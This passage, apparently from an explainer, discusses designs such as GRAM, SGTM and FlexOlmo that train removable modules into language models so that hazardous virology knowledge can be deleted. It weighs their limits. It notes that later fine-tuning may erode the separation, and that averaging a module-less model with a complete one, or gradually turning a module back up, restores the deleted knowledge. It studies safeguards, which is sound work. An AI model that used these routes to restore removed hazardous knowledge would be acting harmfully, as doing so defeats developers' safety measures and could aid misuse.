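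The case for building in removal is fairly strong for subjects that developers already worry about, such as virology. Built-in removal resists relearning about as well as filtering the training data does, tolerates missing labels better, and lets a developer keep the knowledge for users who need it. Post-hoc methods do none of these reliably.

The main objection is that hazardous virology and vaccine research share knowledge. If that knowledge is in the removable module, deleting the module harms vaccine research. If it is in the shared weights, it stays in the network after the deletion. Routing can change how much of it is stored in each place, but cannot avoid both problems. This overlap probably explains part of SGTM's losses in medicine and chemistry. Absorption can make the problem worse, because a module that takes in unlabelled virology can also take in ordinary biology. This is one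 reason to train the shared weights with the module switched off.

Later training could also undo the separation. After the first stage, language models are normally trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would preserve or erode GRAM's separation. If the modules stay attached and all the weights can change, the shared network may learn virology from examples that touch on it. The same could happen to FlexOlmo if someone trained the combined model on several owners' data.

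None of these studies tested merging models after a module was removed. Averaging a model that lacks its virology module with a complete model would restore the module at reduced strength, and Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module up from zero to full strength restores the model's knowledge of that module's subject.

No frontier developer appears to have announced that a released model uses any of these designs, although several already filter their training data. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the company AE Studio, says it has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. According to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which has an obvious interest in the method, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has since called it a promising way to make models with public weights safer. The developer would delete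 the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, so a user could not simply switch them back on.
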